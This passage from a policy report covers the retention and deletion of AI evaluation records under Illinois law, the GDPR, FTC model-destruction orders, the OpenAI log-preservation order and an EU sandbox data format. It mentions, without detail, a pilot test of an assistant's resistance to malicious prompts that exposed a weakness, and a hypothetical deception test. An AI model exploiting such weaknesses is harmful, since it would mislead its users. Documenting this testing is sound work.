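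Illinois added a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid it to copy, keep or remove anything, and may restrict its note-taking. The audit report must describe the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. A second auditor who read the report might still be unable to check the first auditor's evidence unless the developer had chosen to keep it.

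Illinois also requires the published risk summaries to be machine-readable. This helps a shared collection slightly, because software could import the summaries without anyone copying numbers out of a PDF. The summaries would still contain no item-level data.

Lawmakers have been stricter in other fields. A US rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires laboratories that test chemicals to archive raw data and specimens for at least five years after submitting the results. Laboratories have to keep fragile specimens only as long as they can still be evaluated. For AI, the equivalent would be keeping the transcripts and the tested model. A model's weights don't decay as a blood sample does, so there is less reason to excuse developers from keeping them.

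### Laws that require deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long an organisation may keep data about identifiable people. The organisation must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them for their intended purpose. People can also ask for their data to be erased, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. The AI Act doesn't override these rules (Osborne Clarke).

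Transcripts of real conversations are the main problem for an archive. Replacing a user's name with a number doesn't anonymise a transcript if someone could still identify the user from the rest of the conversation. The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research and for archives in the public interest, with safeguards, and an organisation may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. A university that keeps transcripts under controlled access could probably rely on these exceptions, but they are a much weaker basis for publishing the same transcripts online.

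Erasure also conflicts with Every Eval Ever's rule that nobody alters an accepted record. A retraction flag leaves the private text in place, so to comply with a valid erasure request, the maintainers would have to delete the item or the whole file and leave only a notice that something is missing. Testers can avoid most of the problem by using invented customers, as in the airline example.

A regulator can sometimes order a developer to destroy the model too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this in several settlements over unlawfully obtained data:

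- **Everalbum (2021).** The company ran a photo-storage app and, according to the FTC, misled users about face recognition. It had to delete the models it had developed with their photos and videos.
- **WW International (2022).** The company, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. It had to destroy the algorithms built on that data and pay $1.5 million.
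- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain had used face recognition that falsely flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images it had collected, along with the models and algorithms derived from them.

These orders are meant to stop a company from profiting from data it had no right to use. Deleting only the data would leave it with the benefit. The orders were settlements with individual companies over fairly narrow systems, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a large language model. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors required it to destroy its pirated copies of books but not its models.

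Europe's data-protection authorities said in a joint opinion of December 2024 that they could order the erasure of a model trained unlawfully on personal data if milder measures weren't enough. Erasure would usually destroy evidence about how the model behaved. A court or regulator could reduce the loss by letting an independent laboratory test the model first, or by allowing one sealed copy to be kept for research. If outside custodians held copies or shares of the model, their agreements would have to specify what happens to these after an erasure order.

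### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to examine ChatGPT's outputs for copies of their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete those chats.

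On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to start keeping all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

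The GDPR gave European users a right to erasure, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. It is doubtful that this exception covers keeping nearly everyone's deleted chats for a lawsuit in another country. OpenAI had to follow the US court's order or risk sanctions.

The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and Judge Wang formally lifted the order in October at both sides' request. OpenAI went back to its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved and logs from certain accounts the publishers had flagged.

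In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld this in January 2026. OpenAI had sampled them from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so the sample didn't depend on the deleted chats that the preservation order saved. This suggests that a limited sample with the names removed can be more useful to an archive than keeping everything, and it is far easier to justify to the people in the logs.

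The case also shows that one lawsuit can involve demands both to keep and to delete material. In its original 2023 complaint, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models and training sets that contained its articles. If the court granted this, the preserved logs would remain, but nobody could again test the model that produced them.

### Why records for a regulator are not a shared archive

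OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so under the Code of Practice it has to keep its descriptions of the model's safety evaluations until August 2035. Suppose a university researcher devises a new test for deception in 2030, long after the model's retirement. The file could help, but the researcher has no right to see it. The AI Office has that right, but it has to protect trade secrets. If the file contains only descriptions and a few samples, even the Office may be unable to apply the new test.

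The US records are just as closed. In all three states, public-records laws don't cover reports of serious incidents or reports of risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Illinois also exempts the auditor's working papers and the unredacted audit report. These exemptions are reasonable because a report may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed, and developers may write more frankly if competitors can't read their reports. But the exemptions have no end date, so a report stays closed after the hole has been fixed and the model retired.

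The lack of a common format is another obstacle, because each developer writes its own documents and each regulator collects them for its own law. Lawmakers could require developers to keep item-level records in one format, and could also set a date after which approved researchers may apply to see them. These changes could fix much of the problem without weakening secrecy.

### A common data model for EU sandboxes

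A 2026 proposal would give some regulatory tests in the EU such a format. Every member state must set up an AI regulatory sandbox by August 2027. A sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company tries out an AI system, with advice from a public authority, before selling it. The authority writes an exit report at the end. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is also expected to collect combined findings from the sandboxes, which will be difficult if every country stores its results differently.

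*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for these tests, built around a shared data model that extends an existing industry standard for software measurements. The software stores each result with a description of the AI system, the dataset, the test configuration and the relevant legal requirements. The same database can hold the score from an automated bias test and a person's answers to a checklist. A hospital or bank can run the software on its own computers and still produce records in the shared format.

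The team has built the database, a dashboard, a report generator and links to 10 testing tools. The tools test the safety of language models and the performance of older kinds of machine learning. The team checked that each tool's results fit the data model without losing information. Two components also write to a tamper-evident log based on a Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for checking stored files.

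One pilot has used part of the software. The testers evaluated an Italian start-up's assistant that helps companies write GDPR-required risk assessments in English, French and Italian. They ran a public test of resistance to malicious prompts, which exposed a weakness, and a new test of how well the assistant completed the assessments. The results went into the official exit report. The testers ran both tests outside the software and imported the results, so the pilot didn't try the part that runs tests, the questionnaire that describes the system or the complete tamper-evident log. Buscemi and colleagues treat the pilot only as evidence that the storage and reporting parts can work.

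The pilot's import route is encouraging for an archive because old results from other tools could enter the same database. Somebody could also write a converter between this format and Every Eval Ever, but the standard it extends is for measurements, so full transcripts might need separate storage.

Under the proposal, as with any archive of developers' own tests, a company under assessment may influence the choice of tests and can look good by leaving out the ones it would fail. The software records the selection in the report, so the authority can see which tests are missing, but this doesn't stop the company from omitting them. The software sets no retention period, so how long the records last depends on whoever runs the database.

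Sandboxes are also voluntary and mainly suit companies, often small ones, that are preparing a particular product. Few of the large general-purpose models that researchers most want to re-test are likely to go through them. If the format works in sandboxes, the AI Office could ask large developers to use it for the evaluation records they already have to keep under the Code of Practice. No one has announced a plan to do this, and the format does not provide for storing the model itself.
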